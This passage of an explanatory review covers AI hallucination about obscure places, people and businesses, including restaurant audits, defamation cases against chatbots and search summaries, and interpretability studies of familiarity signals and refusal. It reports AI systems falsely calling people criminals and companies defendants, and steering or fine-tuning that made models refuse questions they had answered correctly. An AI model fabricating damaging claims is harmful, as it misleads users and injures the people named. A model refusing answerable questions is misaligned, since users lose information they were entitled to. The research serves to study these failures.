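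Chen and colleagues checked the names against a 2024 database of food venues. A program converted each name into a list of numbers and scored how similar two names were, with 1 for identical names. They counted a name as real if it scored at least 0.9 against a venue close enough to the neighbourhood's centre, meaning that exp(−*d*/5) ≥ 0.135, where *d* is the distance in kilometres. This rule allows distances up to about 10 km, but the reference list covers only venues within 5 km, so the real limit is probably 5 km.

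On average, 31.1% of the names had no match. In the table, the figures for Llama follow from the five-model averages by subtraction.

| Model | Names without a match | Real venues never named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 41% | about 96.5% |

GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than older models from the same companies, but about a quarter of the names they gave still had no match.

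These rates count each different name once per neighbourhood, however many of the 320 users received it. Suppose a model gives 20 real names to 150 users each and 10 invented names to 20 users each. A third of the different names are invented, but they account for 200 of the 3,200 recommendations, or about 6%. Users may see invented restaurants much less often than the table suggests, or more often if the models repeat invented names more than real ones.

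Chen and colleagues mapped how each neighbourhood compared with its city's average. In New York, the rate was lowest in Manhattan and rose towards several neighbourhoods in the outer boroughs. In Houston, it rose from the centre outwards. Chicago's map broadly followed the divide between the North Side and the poorer South and West Sides, while San Francisco's showed no clear pattern.

### Whether obscurity explains the pattern

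To find out which kinds of neighbourhood had more unmatched names, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression with seven neighbourhood characteristics, adjusting for city and model. The table shows how the rate of unmatched names changes when one characteristic is a standard deviation higher (a typical difference between neighbourhoods) and the others stay the same. The coefficients are interpreted here as changes in the rate itself, because their standard errors are too small to be interpreted any other way.

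| Neighbourhood characteristic | Change in names without a match |
|---|---|
| Total visits to food venues | −9.8 points |
| Share of residents with a bachelor's degree | −5.3 points |
| Yelp reviews of the median venue | −2.9 points |
| Population density | −1.3 points |
| Diversity of incomes | −0.1 points (not significant) |
| Share of workers who walk to work | +1.8 points |
| Median household income | +4.4 points |

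The number of reviews comes closest of these to measuring obscurity, because it reflects how much people have written about a typical restaurant in the area. Its effect is modest and in the expected direction.

The much larger effect of visits is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues added up visits to every food venue within 5 km, so the total is high wherever there are many restaurants. Where there are more restaurants, a guessed name is more likely to resemble a real one. The 5 km circle around a central neighbourhood also contains more of the city's famous restaurants. If a model recommends a well-known Manhattan restaurant to someone asking about the far side of Queens, the name counts as a hallucination even though the restaurant exists. The regression doesn't adjust for the number of restaurants, so some of the apparent effect of obscurity may come from models naming real restaurants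 in the wrong place.

The income result is surprising if we expect models to be more accurate about rich areas. Chen and colleagues suggest that affluent and walkable neighbourhoods may have more small, niche restaurants that locals know well but few people write about. They did not test this suggestion, which would fit an explanation based on obscurity.

The income figure is also based on comparing neighbourhoods with equal shares of graduates, but richer neighbourhoods usually have more graduates. For a neighbourhood one standard deviation higher in both income and share of graduates, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a drop of 0.9 points. So the finding doesn't mean that models invent more restaurants in rich areas overall.

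### Places and roads in multiple-choice questions

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested models' knowledge of places, areas and roads with 2,100 questions per city. They took the facts from two public map databases, OpenStreetMap and Foursquare. The questions covered which places exist, how places relate (such as which roads cross), and attributes such as the length of a road.

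One question asked which of three options was a point of interest in Beijing. The options were Haidian Library, which is real, "Silver Spoon Cafe", which a model had invented for the test, and "None of the other options". Choosing the café counted as fabrication, and choosing "none" counted as omission.

The models did poorly. On Beijing questions about which places exist, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 47.7% and GPT-4o scored 40.8%, compared with 41.0% for random guessing. Wang and colleagues found more omissions than they expected and conclude that the main problem was missing knowledge rather than a tendency to invent. The Llama models, however, had a marked tendency to fabricate, which was weaker in the larger models.

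The format probably explains much of the difference from the restaurant audit. A model that didn't recognise any of the places could choose "none", whereas the models Chen and colleagues tested had to fill ten lines with names. Choosing "none" is also a different kind of error, because it denies that a real library exists, as some models denied that new items in Minecraft existed.

This table gives overall scores for four of the models on three cities.

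| Model | Beijing | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.5% | 40.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.4% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3% | 45.7% | 51.5% |

All four models did best on New York. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, did better on Beijing than on London, while the two American models did the reverse. Of the seven models with results for all three cities, only Llama 3.1 8B broke this pattern. The likely reason for the pattern is that Chinese developers train on more Chinese text, so a street in Beijing is less obscure to their models. Wang and colleagues also found lower scores for regions that the training text probably covers less well.

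### What a reported case can establish

News reports and lawsuits can show what happened to a particular person or business, but not how often it happens. Nobody knows how many correct answers the same product gave, and people report only the errors they notice and care about, so a wrong closing time seldom reaches a newspaper.

Reported cases can give the wrong impression of who is most at risk. Suppose a search tool makes a damaging false claim in one out of 100,000 answers about a celebrity and in one out of 100 about a local roofer. If people look up the celebrity ten million times and the roofer 300 times, the tool will give 100 false answers about the celebrity and three about the roofer. The error rate is a thousand times higher for the roofer, but the celebrity is more likely to hear about a false answer and to have a lawyer.

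Some of the complainants are well known. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes a July ruling that Google must face claims by the activist Robby Starbuck. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) summarises a suit by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who lost a concert after an AI-generated summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

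The individual cases are more useful for working out how errors arise. A model can invent something from memory, confuse two people or companies, or retrieve accurate pages and misread them. These errors can look the same to the person they harm. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the product searched the web and, if it did, what the pages contained.

### Inventions that no page supported

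Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. The reply described a man who had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025.

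ChatGPT answered Holmen without searching the web, so the story came from the model. The correct details may have come from its training text or been lucky guesses, and one reply isn't enough to tell which. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and its answers about Holmen no longer contained the murder story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

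An earlier case also involved a person little known outside his own area. Search Engine Journal reports that an Australian mayor threatened legal action in 2023 over ChatGPT's false claim that he had been in prison for bribery.

Australian Tours and Cruises published AI-written articles on its Tasmania Tours website, including one that featured invented hot springs at Weldborough, in north-east Tasmania. According to Great Walks' *Tour website's AI sends visitors to Tassie hotspots that don’t exist* (2026), the article listed the "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026" and described Weldborough Hot Springs as a secluded forest retreat.

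An AI-generated blog post sent travellers to hot springs in Weldborough, a small rural town about 110 km from Launceston that has none. Hundreds of tourists reportedly visited, according to The New Daily's *Tourists flock to Tasmanian hot springs, only to find an AI hallucination* (2026). Newswav's *AI generated blog post sends travellers to imaginary Tasmanian hot springs* describes travellers asking at the local hotel because the post had AI-generated pictures but no directions. The company behind it admitted that its AI had "completely messed up", and the post is no longer online.

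The article's title suggests that someone asked for seven hot springs, which may be more than Tasmania has. Euronews (2026) found that the list included a real site, Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, but also Liawenee, described as the coldest place in Australia. Liawenee's inclusion suggests that the model had run out of suitable places. Requests for ten references on a narrow topic create the same difficulty. It isn't clear whether the writing tool searched the web, but a search could not have found a real hot spring at Weldborough.

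### A lawsuit against other companies

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. In late 2024 its staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that former customers had read on Google that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River.

The false claims appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates at the top of its search results. The complaint in Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) reproduces several of them. For the search "wolf river electric lawsuit", the overview described a current lawsuit by the attorney general over exaggerated savings, high-pressure selling and hidden fees. It linked to four pages as sources.

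| Linked page | What it contained, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| Attorney general's announcement, April 2022 | A lawsuit that listed ten solar-related parties, with no mention of Wolf River |
| KROC News story, April 2022 | The same lawsuit, with no mention of Wolf River |
| *Star Tribune* article on hidden fees | No statement that Wolf River faced a lawsuit from the attorney general |
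| Review on Angie's List | Nothing about such a lawsuit |

The complaint doesn't deny that the last two pages mention Wolf River. The system most likely combined pages about Wolf River with pages about a real lawsuit against other solar companies. If so, it retrieved the lawsuit and attached it to the wrong company, rather than inventing it from memory.

The details changed with the wording of the search, but every version wrongly made Wolf River a party to legal action by the attorney general. One overview dated the lawsuit to 2022. Another dated it to March 2024 and counted Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although the company doesn't lend money. A third referred to court judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

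Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. It claimed losses of $24.7 million for 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court had tested these figures when Google tried to move the case from state to federal court. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The judge did not decide whether the overviews were defamatory.

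The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business. According to the complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the false claims. Most victims of a false summary would have much more trouble tracing a loss to it.

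### The wrong publisher

A German case involved confusion between companies. In January 2026, a search for the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", produced an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion. It connected the publisher with other firms, advised readers what to do, and listed typical tricks, such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and billing them after phone calls that never took place.

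The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, found that the warning didn't refer to the publishers and that none of the linked pages connected them with the other firm. After the publishers complained, later overviews told readers not to confuse the two. This is good evidence that the original error was mistaken identity.

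Some of the overview may have been based on real pages. Google pointed to online reviews from customers who said they had paid for subscriptions they never received, or had received unjustified payment reminders. The court banned most of the statements but refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. A summary like this can mix genuine complaints about one company with accusations against another, and a reader can't separate them without opening the links.

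Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, for which German and European law give search engines some protection. The court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement, because it had its own structure and wording and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The court also rejected the argument that readers could check the links, because the overview was complete and understandable without them.

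The judgment of 28 May 2026 is a preliminary injunction, which the court issued before a full trial. In June, Google told Xpert.Digital that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, and it described the errors as specific and narrow (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

### How search moves the problem

A search product has few pages to retrieve about an obscure company, but the search engine will usually return something anyway. Searching for a famous company's name and "lawsuit" finds plenty of pages about that company, while the same search for a small company may return lawsuits against others because there are no pages about one against it. The model then has to work out which company each statement is about, and it can choose the wrong one. GPT-OSS 120B made a similar mistake in the Minecraft test when it confused the Sulfur Cube with Magma Cubes.

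The wording of the search can make this worse. Google's search box suggested "lawsuit" to people who typed Wolf River's name, and *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to people who typed the publisher's. A search for a company's lawsuit resembles the leading questions in *PhantomBench* because its wording implies that the lawsuit exists.

Wolf River's complaint quotes Google as saying that the suggestions reflect real searches. Few people search for a small company, so a handful of worried customers might be enough to produce a suggestion, which would then lead more people to the false summary. Neither case proves that this happened.

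Search can also find pages that are out of date. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026) reports that thousands of visitors travelled to the village of Jurilovca for a festival of local fish soup after ChatGPT and other systems told them it was taking place. The organisers did not hold it in 2026. An annual village festival may have web pages about earlier years but none announcing that this year's won't happen, so a search could strengthen a wrong answer. The OECD entry is an AI-written summary, so its figure of thousands may be unreliable.

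The restaurant audit gives a better idea of how much search helps, because it counts all the names, not only those that caused trouble. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-6 Luna that could search the web. The share of unmatched names fell significantly in only two of the five cities. Neighbourhoods with high rates of unmatched names without search also tended to have high rates with it (correlation of 0.88).

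One explanation is that the web has too little about restaurants in those neighbourhoods. Another is that many of the unmatched names belong to real restaurants that are too far away or missing from the database, in which case search would not remove them. Chen and colleagues added Yelp listings from 2026 to the database and found that neighbourhood rates kept almost the same order (a correlation of 0.986). Gaps in the database are therefore unlikely to have created the geographical pattern, but they could still have made the overall rate too high. Checking a sample of the unmatched names by hand would help show how many belong to real restaurants.

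The models invented almost no restaurants when the prompt listed 100 real ones and told them to choose ten. On average, though, 41.5% of the listed restaurants were still not recommended to any of the 320 users. The models tended to pass over little-known restaurants. A restaurant's odds of being recommended at least once rose by 39% for each standard deviation increase in its number of Yelp reviews, but by only 2% for each standard deviation increase in its rating.

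## Signals of familiarity inside the model

The audits and court cases concern what a model writes. With an open model, researchers can also read the numbers it computes before it writes anything and check whether those numbers differ between familiar and unfamiliar names. If they do, a model that invents a biography may already contain the information it needs to decline the request.

### Probes, features and steering

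A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses and updates. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that several of these studies use, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token. By the middle layers, the activations at the last token of "Michael Jordan" contain information about the basketball player as well as the word "Jordan". Each token's activations are a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, and any fixed pattern of changes to them is a direction in that space.

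A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the name as known if the total is high. Researchers set the weights using names they have already labelled as known or unknown, then test the probe on other names. The usual score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen known name gets a higher total than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about whether a name is known, but not that the model uses it.

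A sparse autoencoder finds directions without needing labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *a* is that feature's strength at a particular token. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. The features with nonzero strengths often correspond to something a person can name, such as sentiment.

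Steering tests whether a direction affects what a model writes. While the model is running, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations:

new activations = old activations + α × d

If this makes the model decline questions it would normally answer, the direction can control whether it declines. But the model may not rely on that direction without the intervention, especially if the effect appears only at a very large α.

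### Declining by default

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

For each feature, they compared the share of known names that activated it with the share of unknown names that did. The features that best separated known from unknown names across all four kinds of entity were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that activated for unknown names were also more active for songs released after the models were trained.

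Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the unknown-entity feature, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many more than normal. When they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along that feature's direction, it declined far fewer. Adding the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

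The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, which had not yet been fine-tuned to decline to answer. This suggests that pretraining produces a recognition signal and that fine-tuning connects it to declining.

The unknown-entity feature may also interfere with recall. Gemma combines the parts of a name at the name's last token, and later layers use attention to copy facts from there to the place where the answer begins. These layers gave less attention to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced the attention they gave even to a known name.

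Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) proposes that the model declines to answer by default. One group of features is active for any question and makes the model say it has too little information. When the question mentions something familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that group and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

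On this account, a model fabricates when it recognises a name well enough to suppress its default of declining to answer but doesn't have the fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. Claude declined without intervention when asked about a less famous author.

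This mechanism would produce the peak in fabrication that some models show for moderately obscure things. A model recognises the names of famous things and has facts about them, but it has neither recognition nor facts for very obscure things. For many things in between, it recognises the name but lacks the facts. The mechanism can't apply in the same way to a model like Gemma 3 27B, which almost never declined to answer in Li's seven-tier test.

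The evidence from Claude comes from a few prompts, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The researchers also had to push features far above their levels on the original prompts. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, although a simple version of the account predicts it would be.

### Famous, obscure and fabricated Polish names

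An unfamiliar name may belong to something obscure or be made up. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared these cases in Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the test used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 plausible fabrications. Brzezinka read the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

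A trained probe separated famous from fabricated names almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Two measures of how concentrated the activity is within a layer, neither of which needs training, reached 0.95 to 1.00. The first is the sum of *p*² over all the layer's neurons, where *p* is one neuron's share of the layer's total squared activation. Four equally active neurons would give 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, and a hundred would give 0.01. The second is the entropy of the same shares, which rises as activity spreads out. Brzezinka associates unfamiliar names with activity spread over more neurons.

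The table gives results for athletes, using whichever of the two measures worked better. The last column shows the number of famous athletes for whom all five of the model's answers were acceptable under a lenient standard that allowed harmless omissions.

| Bielik model | Famous vs fabricated | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs fabricated | Famous athletes described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
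| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 33 of 42 |

Famous names were as easy to separate from obscure names as from fabricated ones. The obscure names are real, so odd spellings in the fabricated names can't explain this result.

The signal was much worse at separating obscure names from fabricated ones. Each AUROC comes from the best-performing layer, which inflates it. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels for famous and fabricated names, the same procedure still scored about 0.70 or higher in one run out of twenty. The smallest model's 0.70 could therefore be luck. A trained probe reached 0.82 to 0.91 on the same comparison, but it may have learned to recognise unusual strings of letters.

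Brzezinka advises against using the concentration measures to decide whether something exists. They couldn't reliably prevent false denials like those in the Minecraft test.

The signal was similar for different kinds of entity. A probe trained on athletes, writers or musicians worked almost perfectly on the other two. Probes transferred less well between cities and people, with AUROCs as low as 0.64 for a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes. This was partly because the questions asked "what is" a city but "who is" a person. With one neutral wording for both, a probe trained on writers scored 0.999 or better on cities, but one trained on cities still scored only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers.

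Bielik almost never declined to answer. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about people who were obscure or didn't exist, and found two refusals and one hedged reply. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged the models from declining. Gemma-4-12B declined much more often under the same prompt. It declined in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the fabricated ones and 7 of the famous ones.

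Gemma declined more often than Bielik even though its familiarity signal for these Polish names was weaker, so a stronger signal can't explain the difference. Brzezinka attributes it to tuning. The two families differ in other ways too, but the comparison shows that a model with a clear internal signal doesn't necessarily act on it.

A model can also recognise a name without being able to give accurate facts about the person. The smallest Bielik model separated famous athletes from fabricated ones at 0.95, yet gave reliably acceptable answers about only 6 of the 42 famous ones. The models often identified the person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some of the true facts may have been in the weights but hard to recall, as in Calderon and colleagues' tests. A familiarity signal can't distinguish a fact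 that is hard to recall from one the model never stored.

Brzezinka tried to separate correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes using the same activations. The results were inconsistent across models and grading standards. The best well-powered result was a probe score of 0.93 for the 11B model, based on only nine incorrect and 33 correct cases.

Brzezinka reports better results from sampling five answers and measuring how much their meanings differ, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 for detecting incorrect answers. The comparison favours sampling, which was tested on all 126 athletes, while the activations were tested only on the 42 famous ones, where errors are harder to detect. Most answers about the obscure and fabricated athletes would have been wrong, so recognising unfamiliar names would help to detect errors in the full set.

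### Errors that look like correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggests why errors about famous subjects are hard to detect. A model may recall a real association that answers a different question. For example, it may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which often appears with his name in text, rather than in Honolulu. Inside the model, this error could look just like recalling a correct fact.

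To find such errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the predictions changed by more than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because it depended heavily on the name. An "unassociated" error depended on it less, as when the model guesses a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about. The table shows this split for the LLaMA-3-8B results from the first section, grouped by the subject's Wikipedia page views.

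| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors among the least popular subjects and 29% among the most popular, so most errors were unassociated even there. But the cut-off is strict, because many correct answers also fall below the average for correct answers. The method may therefore miss errors that depend on the name about as much as a typical correct answer does.

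The best probe scored 0.93 at separating unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.69 for associated errors. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. Ferrando and colleagues had found a feature in Gemma 2B that distinguished correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.73. The feature was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Scores around 0.7 are well above chance, but a system that used them to block wrong answers would also block many right ones.

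*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* also reports fine-tuning LLaMA to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of the same kind. Teaching a model to decline when its activations show little recall can therefore reduce invention about obscure subjects while leaving many errors about popular ones.

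### Popularity and wording as other explanations

Wikipedia page views alone scored 0.87 at separating LLaMA's unassociated errors from its correct answers, close to the probe's 0.93. A probe might therefore be measuring little more than how prominent a subject is. That would still be useful, but it would tell us less about whether the model has information about that particular subject.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) used questions about capitals that were identical except for the entity named. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B scored 0.98 at identifying the unknown cases, compared with 0.55 for the model's confidence in its answer. Wagner then selected 30 groups of questions matched for population, so that a measure of prominence chosen in advance did no better than chance, and the features still scored 0.96.

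This is good evidence that the signal reflects more than prominence. It doesn't rule out that pretraining frequency affects the signal, because two places with equal populations can appear in very different amounts of text. Matching entities by their counts in an open training corpus would be a stronger test.

The wording of questions can also make a signal look better than it is. Wagner used SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer. Probes on five models separated the two kinds at 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.87. Many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical, so their vocabulary helps identify them.

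Wagner also used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. The word-based classifier scored only 0.59 on it. The probes' scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question did slightly better, at 0.74 to 0.78. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless, at 0.49 to 0.58. So some internal signal remains when the wording of a question is a poor clue, but it is much weaker than the near-perfect scores on SelfAware suggest. CREPE is also only indirect evidence about obscurity, because a question about a famous thing can contain a false assumption.

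Even a moderate signal can help if a separate program reads it. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering. The model challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions, but also 57% of the sound ones. When a probe chose which 35% of questions received this instruction, the model let more false assumptions pass, challenging 42% of them, but it challenged only 14% of the sound questions. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. When the 35% were chosen at random, the model challenged 26% of the false assumptions and 20% of the sound questions, so the improvement came from the probe and not just from giving the instruction less often.

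### From detection to control

The direction that best detects an unfamiliar name is not necessarily one that makes the model decline to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of direction in Gemma 2 2B, using 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe separated the two sets of questions perfectly. The task was easy because the names were obviously invented, but one part of the model also separated obscure real entities from common ones with a score of 0.99.

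The difference between the model's average activations for real and invented entities gave a detection direction that separated the two groups perfectly. But adding this direction to the activations made the model decline less and fabricate more. Amplifying a single feature that was active for unrecognised names, by up to 50 times, had no effect on refusals.

Galeone and colleagues also built directions from the model's output weights. Every token in the vocabulary has a direction that makes the model more likely to write it. For the detection direction, they averaged the directions for five cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for five confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". For the refusal direction, they subtracted the directions for words such as "Yes" from those for words such as "cannot". Adding the detection direction reduced fabrication from about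 70% to 40% on 100 questions about invented things, with no false refusals on 50 questions about real things.

Galeone and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions by its cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, both before and after fine-tuning. Across four models, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the researchers interpret the small positive value as a stable property of these models.

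The choice of words may explain most of that value. The detection and refusal lists both add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the tokens' directions had equal length and were otherwise unrelated, these three shared words alone would produce a cosine of

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) ÷ (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

This would also explain why the figure barely changes between models or with fine-tuning. The main result still holds, because the two directions are nearly at right angles. But the value of 0.12 may be due more to the word lists than to how models connect recognition with refusal.

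Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and steered the model with the result. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented things, and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

This shows that Gemma can decline many more of these questions, but not that the rotation caused the increase, because the test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier trial on 20 easier questions, the original detection direction raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and the rotated one raised them to 90%, one more refusal than the original.

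The angle also doesn't predict how a model responds. Llama 3.2 1B had an angle similar to Gemma's but refused every question about invented things. Fine-tuning seems to matter more. In the base version of Gemma, real entities lay further towards the cautious end of the detection direction than invented ones, and after fine-tuning the order reversed. This fits the idea that post-training determines how a model responds to a familiarity signal it already has.

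### From control to use

Steering can push a feature to values that no ordinary prompt produces. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether, at ordinary values, the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found still affect how often the model declines to answer. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. The share that Gemma 2 2B declined rose from 33% to 79%, confirming the published effect. But the change that steering added was about twice as large as the activations themselves.

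They then set the unknown-entity feature to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of its values without steering. On 400 new questions, Gemma declined 1.5 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2), which is indistinguishable from no effect. At the extreme value that the published steering reaches, the increase was 12 percentage points.

Even those 12 points are far fewer than the 46 from the original steering. Che and Li set the value only at the last token of the name, while the original method also changed every token after it. Most of the original effect may therefore have come from changing the later tokens, although the two experiments also used different questions.

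Another test asked Gemma about the same things under different names. Gemma was about 11 percentage points more accurate with common names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than with rare ones, such as "BFP4F". The known-entity feature was also more active for common names. If the feature caused the better accuracy, copying its value from the common name to the rare one should improve the answers. Copying only that value had no effect (−0.2 points), whereas copying all the activations at the same token recovered nearly the whole gain (10.6 points). The activations at the name therefore contain information that helps Gemma answer, but that information isn't in this one feature.

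Che and Li tested declining in the same way, by exchanging values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. In what they call installation, they copy the value from an unknown name into a question about a known one and check whether the model starts to decline. Removal is the reverse. They copy the value from a known name into a question about an unknown one and check whether the model stops declining. Each result is a share of the normal difference between the two kinds of question:

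installation = increase in declining for known names ÷ normal difference

removal = decrease in declining for unknown names ÷ normal difference

If both percentages were 100%, swapping the values would completely swap the behaviour. Besides the two published features, Che and Li tested a broader direction in each of two models. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations for known and unknown names.

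| Value exchanged | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Broad direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Broad direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |

None of the four effects for the single features was distinguishable from zero. The tests can detect strong effects, since the installation and removal effects were both about 95% for a set of 147 features that help a small model match verbs to singular or plural subjects.

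The broad directions had larger effects, but installing the unknown value had more effect in Llama, while removing it had more effect in Gemma. Llama normally declined about 45 percentage points more often for unknown names than for known ones. Installing the unknown value made it decline about 40 points more often for known names, but removing it from unknown names made it decline only about 3 points less often. In Gemma, the normal difference was 28 points. Installing the value raised the rate of declining by about 7 points, and removing it lowered the rate by about 17.

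A model with more than one signal could produce either pattern. If it declines when either of two signals marks a name as unfamiliar, switching one on makes it decline, but switching one off changes nothing while the other is still on. This resembles Llama. A model that declines only when both signals are on would resemble Gemma, because switching one off stops it from declining but switching one on isn't enough. Che and Li suggest that Llama's weak removal result may also be due to later layers compensating for the edit.

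They also made an unknown name look more familiar in an earlier layer, then restored the broad direction to its original value in a later one. This cancelled 26% of the change's effect on declining in Llama and 9% in Gemma. It would have cancelled the whole effect if the change had acted only through that direction. Either most of the effect didn't depend on that direction, or later layers compensated here too.

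A model may still use a signal even if removing it at one token has little effect. Che and Li found this with a direction that is widely thought to affect whether a model refuses instructions. Removing it at one layer and token reduced refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it from every layer and token reduced them by 45.

Ferrando and colleagues altered Gemma so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, which is closer to the more thorough kind of removal. The altered model declined to answer far less often, which is the best evidence that Gemma uses this direction in some way. But changing every layer could also disrupt other computations that affect declining, so the result can't show that the feature acts as a simple switch.

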